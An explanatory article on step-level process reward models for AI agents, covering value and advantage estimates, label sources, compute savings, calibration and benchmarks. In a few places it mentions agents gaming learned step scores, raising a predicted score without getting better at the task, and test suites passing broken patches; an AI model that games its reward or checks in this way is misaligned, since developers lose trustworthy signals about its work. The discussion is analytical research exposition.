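# Learned step-level reward models for AI agents as substitutes for full rollouts and as dense training rewards

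## What does a step-level reward model do, and which costs does it avoid?

A step-level reward model is a learned model that gives a numerical score to each step of an unfinished attempt at a task. Depending on the model's training, the score estimates either how the attempt will end or how good the latest step was. Most of the literature calls it a process reward model, or PRM. Researchers first built these models to check mathematical solutions line by line. More recently they have built them for AI agents, which are language models that act in an environment over many steps through tool calls, commands or clicks.

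Step-level reward models are attractive for agents largely because they could reduce the need to run each attempt to the end and check the result. An agent may take dozens or hundreds of steps before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. A usable score at step 14 would let a developer stop a hopeless attempt early or choose between two possible next commands. It could also provide feedback on individual steps during training. But the score is only a prediction, and an agent that learns to raise it may not get better at the task.

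### One repair, in 40 steps

Take a coding agent with a bug report: a library crashes when it reads a date field that someone left empty. The agent can run commands in a sandbox, a closed-off copy of the project, and it sees the output of each command. At step 1 it lists the files. By step 9 it has a short script that triggers the crash. It edits, reruns the script, backs out, edits somewhere else, and at step 40 it submits its changes as a patch. (The example is invented, as are its probabilities.)

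An episode is the whole attempt, from bug report to patch. A prefix is the part that has happened so far, so the prefix at step 14 contains the bug report, 14 commands and their outputs. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing the next action from the prefix. In practice, it is the language model being trained, which assigns a probability to every command it might write. A rollout is a run of the policy in the environment, starting from the beginning or from some prefix. Two rollouts from the same prefix can end differently because the policy samples its actions from those probabilities.

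When the agent finishes, a program called the verifier checks the real result. For a repair, the verifier is usually a test suite. *SWE-Master* (2026), a project on training software-engineering agents, applies the agent's patch to the original code in an isolated container and then runs two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests reproduce the bug, and the pass-to-pass tests check behaviour that already worked. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, so a patch that passes 99 of 100 tests gets 0. This is an outcome reward, meaning one given only once, at the end, for success or failure. Here it provides a single bit for 40 steps of work and doesn't show which steps mattered.

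Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, has a standard quantity for the missing information. The value of a prefix is the final reward to expect if a given policy carries on from there. With a reward of 0 or 1 this is simply a probability, and Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, define it that way for coding agents:

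V(h) = Pr(the finished episode passes the tests | prefix h, policy π continues)

If 100 rollouts from the same prefix produce 20 working patches, V(h) is about 0.20. V(h) depends on the policy as well as the prefix, so it goes up if a stronger agent takes over the same half-finished repair.

Q(h,a) is the same probability once the agent has chosen action a at prefix h. V(h) is the average of Q(h,a) over the actions the policy might choose, weighted by how often it chooses them. The advantage of an action is the difference:

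A(h,a) = Q(h,a) − V(h)

Suppose that at step 14 the agent keeps browsing files with probability 0.75, which leaves a 0.10 chance of success, and tries an edit and reruns its script with probability 0.25, which leaves a 0.50 chance. Then V(h) = 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.20, so the trial edit has an advantage of +0.30 and browsing has an advantage of −0.10. Advantages weighted by the policy's action probabilities always average to zero, so they only measure how good an action is relative to the agent's average behavior at this point.

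In mathematics, the next state is the text so far plus one more line. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) can therefore treat the advantage of a step as the change in the chance of success from one prefix to the next. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) points out that agents act in outside environments, where the same action can have different effects. If a download times out at step 20, the chance of success drops, and the drop reflects bad luck as well as the quality of the command.

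### Three things a score can mean

A step's score might mean that the step is correct, that the episode will probably succeed from there, or that the step improved the chances of success. People call all three process rewards, but the same step can score high on one and low on another.

Suppose that at step 14 the agent does try the edit. With one command, it changes the function that formats dates and reruns its script. The edit is wrong because the fault is in the function that reads dates, and the agent will have to undo the change. But the new error message shows where the fault is. The step scores 0 for correctness, 0.50 as a forecast (even odds), and +0.30 for improvement, which quite possibly makes it the best step of the whole repair. A developer who blocked every incorrect step would have blocked this one, even though it located the fault.

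A poor step can also get a high forecast if it starts from a promising position. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, a search procedure compares candidate steps from two prefixes and keeps those with the highest chance of success. It keeps a step that lowered the chance by 0.05 and discards the weaker prefix, where another step had raised the chance by 0.20.

Step-level reward models were first trained to judge whether a step was correct, and in mathematics it mattered less whether the score meant correctness or eventual success. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained two kinds of reward model on grade-school word problems. For the outcome-supervised model, they labelled every step of a solution by whether the solution's final answer was right, so the model learned to predict eventual success.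 For the process-supervised model, human annotators marked the first major mistake, defined as a step that states something incorrect or that would have to be undone to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake were labelled correct, and the mistake and all later steps were labelled incorrect. When the models picked among 96 sampled solutions per problem, the final-answer error was 14.8% with the outcome-supervised model and 14.1% with the process-supervised one.

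Surprisingly, the outcome-supervised model agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained to predict only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer internally. They also warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where wrong reasoning rarely leads to the right number, although one sampled solution reached the correct answer of 12 by claiming that "there are 2 days in a day". In 2023, Lightman and colleagues also used human labels to train models to score correct steps above incorrect and irrelevant ones. Setlur and colleagues consider this approach too expensive to scale.

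The possible meanings of a step's score differ more for agents than for written mathematical solutions. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent's actions have no clear-cut correctness. A web agent that clicks the wrong button can press "back" and lose almost nothing. An agent that has to post a comment may first need to leave the page for the login form, which looks like a move away from the goal but is necessary. Xi and colleagues call the chance of success "promise" and the change in it "progress", and they train one model to capture both. The mathematical labelling scheme also fits agents badly because it marks every step after an error as incorrect, which makes sense only when the error stays on the page, as it does in a written solution. The repair agent can delete its bad edit at step 15 and be better off than before it made the edit.

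### What else can score an agent

*SWE-Shepherd* (2026) describes a typical step-level reward model for coding agents. The model takes the problem statement, the recent history and one candidate action as input. A pretrained language model processes this text, and a small added layer converts its final internal state into a single number, trained to match a target between 0 and 1. Other reward models write a critique first and derive the score from it. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls these generative models and notes that they give richer feedback but usually respond more slowly.

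An outcome reward model scores only the finished attempt. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) presents one for coding agents that works without running tests. In a common design, described in *SWE-World* (2026), the model is asked whether the attempt succeeded, and the score is the probability it gives to YES relative to NO. Such a model can replace the test suite, but the agent still has to finish the attempt before the model can score it.

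A "process reward model" does not always score individual steps. The one in *SWE-TRACE* (2026) gives a single score to the completed episode, based on how orderly the search, editing and checking were. It evaluates the process, but only after the episode ends, so it can't be used to stop or steer the agent partway through.

Unlike all of these, a verifier checks a fact and predicts nothing. Verifiers can also work step by step where the task allows it. *ProCredit* (2026) measures progress as the fraction of a task's acceptance checks that pass in the current state of the environment. Looking something up leaves that fraction unchanged, and a wrong modification can lower it. The fraction is reliable, but it isn't a value, because an agent that has spent ten steps finding the right file still scores zero even though its chance of success is much higher than before. *Program Learning with Verifiable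 Rewards* (2026) argues for programmatic step checks on the grounds that learned step scores are opaque and open to gaming, and *VeriGate* (2026) also warns against using learned step scores as the main reward. But someone has to write the checks, and nobody knows how to do that for most intermediate steps of an open-ended repair.

Another option is a prompted judge, a general-purpose language model given grading instructions but no special training. The agent-training framework *Orchard* (2026) includes a prompt for scoring a coding agent's entire episode on seven dimensions, mostly about how well the agent checked its own work, while disregarding as far as possible whether the tests passed. A judge can also grade prefixes of an episode, which is how Yao and colleagues build their early predictor. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026)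 studied 499 episodes in which agents had to locate the right file, and found a systematic bias in judges given the full record. Their results suggest that process grades often track whether a step looks relevant rather than whether it contributed to the result.

### The costs a score can avoid

Most obviously, a step-level reward model can avoid the compute needed to finish an episode. In experiments by Yao and colleagues on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, one complete attempt with the model Nemotron 3 Ultra used about 3.15 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Failed attempts can also be long, because an agent with a wrong hypothesis opens files and makes edits that fit it, so an early mistake can lead to a long, coherent and useless episode. In a 40-step episode, a reliable forecast at step 14 would save the remaining 26 steps.

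A learned reward model also avoids running the tests. Each patch needs a container with the right version of the project, and the test suite takes time to run. Yao and colleagues describe test execution as an important bottleneck in training agents. Many tasks have no test suite, and for those a learned score may be the only practical signal.

The largest saving is in valuing the individual steps. Without a learned model, the direct way to estimate V at a prefix is to roll the policy out from there several times and count the successes. Suppose a developer wants eight continuations after each of the 40 steps, and suppose each continuation also ends at step 40. After step 1 there are 39 steps left to run, after step 2 there are 38, and so on down to none:

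39 + 38 + … + 1 + 0 = 780, and 8 × 780 = 6,240 environment steps

The original episode took 40 steps. The continuations also produce 312 patches, each of which needs a run of the test suite. A trained step-level model replaces the continuations and test runs with 40 model calls, one per prefix, and no environment steps. The difference is larger for longer episodes because the total number of continuation steps grows roughly with the square of the episode's length. For a 200-step episode, the continuations take 159,200 steps.

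Even that much computation gives only a rough estimate. When the true value is 0.50, an estimate from eight continuations has a standard error of about 0.18. The +0.30 at step 14, the best step of the repair, is the difference between two such estimates, one before the step and one after. Its standard error is about 0.23, so it would be hard to distinguish from noise. Xi and colleagues object to both the computation and the variance, and Yao and colleagues call sampled continuations impractical for long tasks. A learned model still takes computation to build, because training requires labelled prefixes and some developers get the labels by sampling such continuations. But the developer does this once, for training, rather than for every new episode.

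### Two procedures that use scores

Best-of-n selection is the simplest use of a reward model. The agent attempts the same task n times, the model scores the attempts, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.3 and n = 8, a perfect selector would therefore succeed 94% of the time and a random one 30%, with a learned selector usually somewhere in between. Selecting among complete attempts avoids only running the tests, since all eight attempts still have to run to the end, which took about 25 million tokens per task in the Nemotron experiments. The alternative is to select at every step. Choudhury samples several candidate actions at each turn, scores them, and has the agent execute only the one with the highest score, so only one episode runs in the environment.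 This requires the reward model to score actions accurately before their effects have been observed.

Group-relative training, of which GRPO is the best-known method, uses comparison to change the policy itself. Suppose the current policy makes eight attempts at one task. Each attempt gets a reward, and the training procedure subtracts the group's average from it. With two successes in eight, the average is 0.25, so the successful episodes get +0.75 and the failures get −0.25. The update then makes the actions in the successful episodes more likely and those in the failures less likely. The group average is in effect an estimate of V at the start of the task, from eight rollouts. Estimating V this way at every later step would take 6,240 environment steps, so the plain method gives every step of an episode the same credit. Even a very good step in a failed episode gets −0.25. If all eight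 attempts fail, the differences are all zero and the policy learns nothing from 320 steps. This happens even if, in an example from Yao and colleagues, one attempt reproduced the bug and found the responsible module while another wandered through unrelated files. A step-level score could distinguish those two attempts. It could also supply a dense reward, one that arrives at many steps of an episode, so that all 40 steps need not get the same credit.

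## How is a model trained to predict the end of an unfinished episode?

Training a step-level reward model is mostly ordinary supervised learning. The developer collects episode prefixes, attaches a target number to each one, and adjusts the model's parameters until its scores come close to the targets. The hard part is finding the targets, because the record of an unfinished episode doesn't include its chance of success. The developer has to get that number from human annotators, extra rollouts, a search, the model's own later forecasts, or a comparison of finished episodes.

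Most methods measure the model's error with cross-entropy. For a score s between 0 and 1 and a target y, the loss is

L = −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)]

When the target y is 1, the loss is near zero for a score near 1 and grows without limit as the score approaches 0. Suppose the model can't distinguish between 100 prefixes, so it gives them all the same score, and 20 of them have target 1 while 80 have target 0. The score that minimises the average loss is 0.20, the fraction with target 1. A model can therefore learn probabilities from targets that are all 0 or 1. Squared error, the other common choice of loss, has the same property.

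### Labels from people

For human labels, the target is 1 if the annotator accepts the step and 0 otherwise, and the loss is the sum of the cross-entropy over all steps of a solution. Lightman and colleagues used three classes (good, neutral and bad), but *Math-Shepherd* (2023) found little difference between using two classes and using three.

Human labels cover only the solutions that annotators read. In PRM800K, the dataset from Lightman's project, GPT-4 wrote those solutions. Shao and colleagues built an automatically labelled dataset four times as large. For LLaMA models' solutions to MATH, the harder of their two benchmarks, it produced a better reward model than PRM800K did. They credit both the dataset's size and the closer match between its solutions and the ones the reward model later scored. The comparison therefore doesn't show that automatic labels are more accurate than human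 ones.

### Labels from continuations

Shao and colleagues replaced the annotators with a second language model, the completer. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, which makes the label a forecast. The completer reads the problem and the solution so far and writes N different endings, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The soft label is the share of endings that are right:

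y_soft = (number of correct endings) / N

The hard label is 1 if at least one ending is correct and 0 if none is. If two of eight endings are correct, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1. The completer generated eight endings after every step of about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems and 270,000 solutions to MATH problems.

The soft label is an unbiased estimate of V for the completer. A model trained on hard labels instead learns to predict the chance that at least one of N tries succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − V)ᴺ. With eight tries, a prefix with V = 0.20 scores about 0.83, while prefixes with V = 0.50 and V = 0.90 both score above 0.99, so hard labels mainly separate hopeless prefixes from the rest.

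Shao and colleagues checked both kinds of label against 160 steps they had annotated by hand. With a large completer and four endings per step, the hard labels were right 86% of the time. They became less accurate with more endings, probably because a completer with enough tries will sometimes reach the right answer from a wrong step. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones as the number of endings grew. Reward models trained on the two kinds still performed about equally well at selecting solutions, and Shao and colleagues used hard labels because they fit easily into standard language-model training.

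Writing endings after every step takes a lot of compute. For mathematics, *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) proposes reducing it with a binary search for the first wrong step. The completer starts from the middle of the solution. If some endings succeed, the search moves to the second half, and if none does, it moves to the first. A 40-step solution needs about six sets of endings instead of 40. But this works only if a solution stays wrong once it has gone wrong, so it doesn't apply to agents that can undo their mistakes.

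Choudhury adapted continuation labels to agents in 2025, in a system called AgentPRM. (Xi and colleagues gave the same name to a different system later that year.) To continue an agent's work from the middle of an episode, the developer must first restore the environment to exactly that point. Choudhury avoids this by running whole episodes, several per task, and grouping the ones that pass through the same prefix h and take the same action a. The target is the average reward of the group:

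Q̂(h,a) = average of R over the episodes in G(h,a)

Here G(h,a) is the group and R is the reward that an episode collects from that point on. The model trains on these averages with a cross-entropy loss. When computing R, the general form of the method also multiplies each reward by a factor γ for every step until it arrives. With γ = 0.99, a guaranteed success 26 steps away has a target of 0.77, so a discounted score depends on both how likely success is and how soon it comes.

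Choudhury tested the system in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent has at most 30 steps to find, heat, clean and move household objects. Separate episodes often repeat the same opening moves. But two repair agents will almost never write the same 14 commands and get the same outputs, so most groups in a coding environment would contain one episode, and the target would be that episode's outcome. This label is still unbiased, but it has the maximum possible noise.

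The reward model and the policy then improve in turns. The current policy plays 10,000 episodes, the reward model trains on the resulting averages, and reinforcement learning looks for a new policy π that maximises

E[Q(h,a)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_old)

The KL term measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from those of the policy that played the episodes, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The new policy then plays the next 10,000 episodes, and the cycle runs three times in all. Choudhury penalises distance from the previous policy, rather than from the original model as many training methods do, because the reward model was trained on the previous policy's episodes and becomes less accurate as the agent moves away from them.

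He also tried a relative version. It takes two actions at the same prefix whose targets differ by at least some margin, and trains the model to score the better one, a⁺, above the worse one, a⁻:

L = −log σ(Q(h,a⁺) − Q(h,a⁻)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The model trained to compare two actions performed about as well as the one trained to give each action an absolute score, although comparing should be easier. This is perhaps because a prefix that the agent visited only once can't supply a pair, so it drops out of the comparison data.

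For tasks with no outcome check, Choudhury proposes InversePRM, which learns from expert demonstrations. It trains a classifier with steps from 10,000 expert episodes as positive examples and steps from the agent's own episodes as negative ones. The classifier's input is Q(h,a) − γQ(h′,a′), the score of a step minus the discounted score of the next one, which equals the immediate reward if Q is a true value. Because nobody checks how the agent's episodes ended, a good step still counts as negative if the agent took it.

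### Labels from search trees

Independent continuations spend as much effort on hopeless actions as on promising ones. Monte Carlo tree search concentrates on the promising ones. Zhai, Yang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, used it to label actions in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and HotPotQA, a set of questions that take several lookups to answer. In their tree, every node is a prefix and every branch an action. Each iteration walks down from the start of the task and picks, at every level, the node with the highest value of

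V(h) + √(η ln N(parent) / N(h))

N is the number of visits, and the second term, weighted by η, favours nodes that the search has rarely visited. At the end of the path, the agent samples several new actions and continues until the episode ends. The final reward then updates the running average V of every node along the path. By default, the search runs for 30 iterations.

Zhai and colleagues don't train on these averages directly, because so few iterations give inaccurate values. They do trust them to rank actions. They take the most successful path in the tree and pair each of its actions with the lowest-valued alternative at the same point. The reward model consists of two copies of a small language model, a trained copy π_φ and a frozen one π_ref, and its score for an action is

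s(h,a) = β log [π_φ(a|h) / π_ref(a|h)]

The score is positive if training has made the action more probable. The loss is Choudhury's relative loss with s in place of Q, which is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Fewer than 400 pairs, from about 250 tasks, were enough for a clear improvement on HotPotQA. But the score only ranks actions and doesn't estimate the chance of success, so a developer can't use it to stop every episode whose chance is below 10%.

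Because the search keeps returning to promising branches, V reflects how well the agent does with the search's help, which is usually higher than its chance of success alone. Collecting the labels also requires an environment that can be restored to an earlier state, which is easy in a simulated shop but impossible after an agent has sent a real email.

In *AgentPro*, Deng, Fan and colleagues (2025) also attribute their labels to Monte Carlo tree search, but their algorithm builds no tree. After each step, it runs up to three separate continuations, stopping at the first success, and labels the step positive if any continuation succeeds. This is Math-Shepherd's hard label applied to agents, with ordinary cross-entropy as the loss. Stopping early saves computation on promising steps. If each continuation has a 50% chance of success, the procedure needs 1.75 continuations on average, while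 a step from which no continuation succeeds always takes all three. Deng and colleagues also tested other maximums on HotPotQA, where the agent trained with the resulting reward model answered 32% of questions correctly with a maximum of one continuation per step, 39% with three, 41% with five, and 42% with seven or nine.

### Labels from the model's own forecasts

Xi and colleagues train their AgentPRM without running any continuations from the middle of an episode. They use temporal-difference learning, where the model's forecasts at later steps are part of the training target for an earlier step. If the score jumps from 0.2 to 0.5 between steps 14 and 15, the forecast at step 14 was probably too low, and training can correct it without waiting for the test results.

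Let M_t be the model's score after action t, and let δ_t = M_t − M_(t−1) be the change. At the last step, the real outcome takes the place of the forecast. Without discounting, the target is

Q̂_t = M_(t−1) + δ_t + λδ_(t+1) + λ²δ_(t+2) + …

The sum of weighted changes is generalised advantage estimation, a standard tool of reinforcement learning. Rearranging the terms makes Q̂_t a weighted average of the forecasts from step t onwards and the final outcome. At d steps from the end, the outcome has weight λᵈ. With λ = 1, the target would be the outcome alone. Xi and colleagues use λ = 0.95, so the outcome has a weight of 0.77 five steps before the end. At step 14 of the 40-step repair, its weight is only 0.26, and the model's own forecasts account for the rest. Those forecasts are poor at first, and the real outcomes influence the early steps only over repeated rounds of training. The targets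 vary less than single outcomes, but a systematic error in the late forecasts spreads to the early ones.

The model trains on two losses at once, one for what Xi and colleagues call promise and one for progress:

L_promise = ½(M_t − Q̂_t)²

L_progress = [(M_t − M_(t−1)) − (Q̂_t − Q̂_(t−1))]²

The promise loss and the progress loss use the same targets, so the progress loss adds no new information, but it changes which errors are penalized most. If a model's scores are 0.1 too high at every step, its promise loss is 0.005 per step and its progress loss is zero. If the scores are alternately 0.1 too high and 0.1 too low, the promise loss is the same, but the progress loss is 0.04 per step. This makes sense if the developer cares about the change from step to step. However, the derivation assumes that an action always has the same effect, so the model attributes even a drop caused by bad luck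 to the agent's command.

Xi and colleagues compared the number of tokens needed to produce the two kinds of label. For continuation labels, they ran one episode per task and 16 continuations after each step. For their own method, they ran 16 whole episodes per task. The continuation labels took 1.9 times as many tokens in WebShop and 2.8 times as many in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions. These episodes are short, at most six steps in WebShop and 20 in BabyAI. For a 40-step episode, continuation labels would take 12,520 environment steps and their method would take 640, a ratio of almost 20.

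Their reward model also selected better episodes than one trained on continuation labels, but that comparison is less convincing. The continuation labels were hard (1 if any try succeeds, 0 otherwise), so with 16 tries a prefix with V = 0.20 gets a 1 about 97% of the time. The labels also came from a single episode per task, so the competing model was trained on a much narrower range of prefixes.

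### Step scores from outcomes alone

A model can also learn to score steps without any step labels. PRIME, a method that Cui and colleagues published in 2025 for single answers rather than agents, uses the same log ratio as Zhai and colleagues but computes it for every token. Cross-entropy training raises the sum of these log ratios over the whole answer when the answer is correct and lowers it when the answer is incorrect. Each token's log ratio then serves as its reward. If correct answers tend to contain a certain step that incorrect ones lack, the model can separate the sums by raising the log ratios of the tokens in that step.

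Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, developed this idea into iStar, a method for agents. They argue that rewards for single tokens are too fine-grained for long episodes and make training noisy, and that PRIME's cross-entropy loss limits it to tasks with a yes-or-no outcome. They also object to grouping identical states, as Choudhury does, because such states are rare in open-ended environments. iStar scores each action as a whole, including the reasoning that the agent writes before it:

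r_t = β log [π_φ(a_t|h_t) / π_old(a_t|h_t)]

π_old is the agent's policy before the current update, and π_φ is the reward model, by default a second language model that starts from the same weights as the agent. The training data are pairs of finished episodes of the same task, a better one τ⁺ and a worse one τ⁻:

L = −log σ(Σ r_t over τ⁺ − Σ r_t over τ⁻)

The pairs come from the eight attempts per task that group-relative training already collects, so the labels need no extra rollouts. Any measure that can rank two episodes works. In SOTOPIA, a set of simulated conversations with social goals, an episode counted as positive if its goal score was above 6 out of 10.

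Suppose π_old chooses the edit at step 14 with probability 0.25, as before, and π_φ gives it a probability of 0.40. With β = 0.05, the value used in the iStar experiments, the reward for the edit is 0.05 × ln(0.40/0.25), or about +0.02. The probability of browsing falls from 0.75 to 0.60, so its reward is about −0.01. These rewards don't measure the probability of success, and iStar rescales them within each group of episodes before using them.

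The loss depends only on the sum of each episode's step scores, so a single pair of episodes can't show which step deserves the credit. The division among steps comes from comparing many pairs and from the requirement that the probabilities in π_φ add up to 1 at every prefix. Liu and colleagues show that their loss is equivalent to a standard preference model with a reward for each step. This doesn't show that a step with a high reward raised the chance of success. Their main evidence that the rewards are useful is that agents trained with them performed better.

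### How noisy the labels are

A soft label from N independent continuations has a standard error of

√(V(1 − V) / N)

At V = 0.5 and N = 8, the standard error is 0.18, which is why the best step of the repair was hard to detect. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 0.25/0.05² = 100 continuations per prefix, or 78,000 environment steps for the whole 40-step episode. If V is 0.20, all eight continuations fail 17% of the time, and the prefix then gets the same label as a hopeless one.

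Training doesn't usually need a precise label for each prefix, because the errors in unbiased labels average out over many similar prefixes. With a budget of 800 continuations, a developer could run 100 from each of eight prefixes or one from each of 800. The second plan makes each label much noisier but usually trains a better model, because it covers a hundred times as many situations. Precise labels matter more for testing, when the developer wants to know whether a score of 0.50 at a particular prefix is right.

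The number of labels can also overstate the amount of data. If every prefix of a failed 40-step repair gets the label 0, those 40 labels come from one run of the test suite. Choudhury's 10,000 episodes, at about 15 actions each, contain around 150,000 steps but only 10,000 independent outcomes. In one of his experiments, the agent's success rate fell by half early in training, which he attributes to noise in a reward model trained on 10,000 episodes.

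Other errors never average out, however many prefixes the developer collects. Hard labels are too high for every prefix with a middling chance of success. A test suite that misses a particular bug will pass the same broken patch every time, and a reward model trained on its results will learn to predict success from prefixes that lead to that patch.

### Whose success the label predicts

Every continuation comes from some policy, and the label describes that policy's chances. Suppose training reverses the repair agent's habits at step 14, so that it browses with probability 0.25 and tries the edit with probability 0.75, and changes nothing else. Then V, which was 0.20, becomes

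V(h) = 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.40

The chance of success has doubled from 0.20 to 0.40, although the prefix is identical. The advantage of the edit has dropped from +0.30 to +0.10 because the agent now normally makes that edit. A reward model trained on the old labels still predicts a 0.20 chance of success and an advantage of +0.30.

In this example the old model ranks the two actions correctly, but that isn't guaranteed. Opening a debugger may waste time for an agent that can't interpret its output and be the best available move for one that can. A reward model trained on the weak agent's labels would then steer the strong agent away from the debugger.

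Shao and colleagues saw a similar problem. They trained a Mistral model against their reward model using the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO, then used the same reward model to choose among 256 answers from the improved model. Before the training, choosing by score was more accurate on MATH than a majority vote, at 37.3% to 35.1%. Afterwards it was less accurate, at 41.1% to 42.3%. They suspect that the original reward model was no longer good enough for the stronger policy. The evidence is weak, since the final gap is only six problems out of 500 and choosing by score was still more accurate on the grade-school problems. Zhai and colleagues also found smaller gains when they used their reward model with agents other than the one that had generated its labels, though those agents had less room for improvement.

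This dependence also complicates the choice of completer. Shao and colleagues got labels closer to human judgement from a larger completer, and from one trained on the questions. Those labels are better if the score is meant to measure correctness, but they are too optimistic as a forecast of how well a weaker agent will do.

Labels also depend on the agent's tools and limits. Xi and colleagues allow six steps in WebShop, and Zhai and colleagues allow ten. An agent that has three more pages to check after step 5 can still succeed with a ten-step limit but not with a six-step limit, and the prefix may not show which limit applies. A shorter timeout, a missing search tool or a sandbox without network access can also change the value of old prefixes. After such a change, the developer has to collect new labels or at least check the old scores against new rollouts.

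The training methods differ most in whether and how often they update the reward model as the agent improves. Choudhury collects new episodes and retrains the reward model in each of three rounds. iStar updates it at every training step, using the same episodes that train the agent. Deng and colleagues leave theirs unchanged through five rounds of agent training, so by the last round none of its labels come from the agent it is scoring.

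### Paying for the rollouts in advance

The developer pays for the labelling rollouts before the reward model exists, and only later use can repay the cost. If C is the cost of labelling and S is the cost saved each time a score replaces rollouts, the model breaks even after

n* = C / S

queries. Strictly, C should include the compute for training the model, and S should be net of the cost of running it.

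Choudhury's first round can serve as an example. It took 10,000 episodes of about 15 steps, so C is 150,000 environment steps. Suppose a developer would otherwise value every step of a new 15-step episode with eight continuations. That takes 8 × (14 + 13 + … + 0) = 840 environment steps, or 56 per scored step. Then

n* = 150,000 / 56 ≈ 2,700 scored steps

or about 180 episodes. Group-relative training with eight attempts per task would get there after 23 tasks. But if the alternative is merely to let each episode run to its end once, a score saves only about seven steps on average, and n* rises to about 21,000.

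The count restarts whenever the labels go out of date. Choudhury's method uses 30,000 episodes over three rounds, and each reward model guides one round of training before a new one replaces it. A developer who keeps the same agent and tools for a year can spread C over every episode run in that time. iStar reduces C to the compute for training and running a second language model, because the agent's own training would have produced the episodes anyway. This reduction applies only to developers who are already training an agent, on tasks where they can rank the finished episodes.

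## How accurate are the scores, and what accuracy does each use need?

A reward model can misrank attempts, or give them inaccurate scores even when the ranking is right. Some uses need only a correct ranking and others also need accurate scores, so a developer can't judge from one accuracy figure whether a model is good enough.

### Order and calibration

The usual measure of order is AUC, short for "area under the curve". Pick one successful episode and one failed episode at random. AUC is the probability that the successful one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

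AUC = Pr(score of a success > score of a failure)

Suppose three successes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two failures score 0.6 and 0.2. These make six success-failure pairs, and only the pair 0.4 and 0.6 is in the wrong order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores have an AUC of 0.5.

Calibration is the agreement between scores and frequencies. If ten episodes score 0.9 and six of them succeed, the gap is 0.3. The expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts all episodes into bins by score and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of episodes:

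ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |share of successes in bin m − average score in bin m|

Suppose 30 more episodes score 0.2 and six of them succeed. Their gap is zero, so the ECE over all 40 episodes is 10/40 × 0.3 + 30/40 × 0 = 0.075.

Scores can rank attempts perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If every score s is replaced with 0.45 + 0.1s, then 0.9 becomes 0.54 and 0.1 becomes 0.46, but the ranking and the AUC stay the same. A rule that stops episodes scoring below 0.3 now stops nothing, and a rule that accepts patches scoring above 0.8 accepts nothing. A developer who notices can fix this by checking a few hundred finished episodes and moving the threshold, but rescaling can't fix scores that don't separate good attempts from bad ones.

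### What selection, gates and training need

Best-of-n selection only requires the best attempt at each task to score highest, because the developer discards the rest. The squeezed scores above would therefore select the same patches as the original ones.

A gate needs calibrated scores because it usually judges one action or episode at a time, without alternatives to compare it with. If the developer wants to stop repairs with less than a 10% chance of success, repairs scored 0.10 have to succeed 10% of the time. Calibration matters most near the threshold. For this gate, it makes little difference whether repairs scored 0.7 succeed 60% or 80% of the time.

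Group-relative training needs the differences between scores within a group to be correct. Yao and colleagues state the condition as s(h) = V(h) + b, where s(h) is the model's score, V(h) is the true value, and b is any error that is the same for every attempt in the group. The group's average score also contains b, so subtracting the average removes it. A model could score every attempt at one task 0.3 too high and every attempt at another 0.2 too low, and the updates would be the same as with perfect scores.

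A reward model that ranks attempts in the right order can still mislead training. Suppose three attempts have true values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the model scores them 0.1, 0.85 and 0.9. The middle attempt's true value equals the group average, so its advantage should be zero. But its score is 0.23 above the average score, so training reinforces it almost as strongly as the best attempt. Yao and colleagues show that when the order is right, each pair of attempts taken alone pushes the policy in the right direction, but the combined update from many wrongly weighted pairs can push it in a different direction.

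Random errors in the scores average out over many groups, as they do with noisy labels, but errors that always favour the same habit don't. This averaging may be why training can work with rather inaccurate scores. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, the agent improved even though a judge of unfinished episodes agreed with the final test results on only 60.9% of pairs.

Developers usually compute AUC and ECE over the episodes of all tasks together, which can hide whether a model distinguishes better from worse attempts at the same task, as selection and training require. For example, suppose nine of ten attempts succeed on an easy task and one of ten succeeds on a hard task. A model that recognises only the task gives every easy attempt 0.9 and every hard attempt 0.1. Its ECE is zero, and its AUC is 0.90 because, of the 100 pairs of a success and a failure, 81 are in the right order, 18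 are ties and one is wrong. Yet all attempts at the same task get the same score, so selection is random and the scores provide no signal for group-relative training.

### How well models judge single steps

Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether models can judge the individual steps of agents that use tools. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 episodes from five language models on 200 tasks, including web research, function calls and simulated customer service. Human experts labelled all 8,509 agent steps as +1 (correct and useful), 0 (neutral or exploratory) or −1 (wrong or harmful). Steps that depend on an earlier error also count as −1 until the agent corrects it or moves on to something unrelated.

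Two annotators labelled each episode independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps. They could see labels suggested by three language models, and these suggestions might have influenced them. To check, Fan and colleagues had different people label 100 of the episodes without suggestions. These labels matched the originals on 84.1% of steps.

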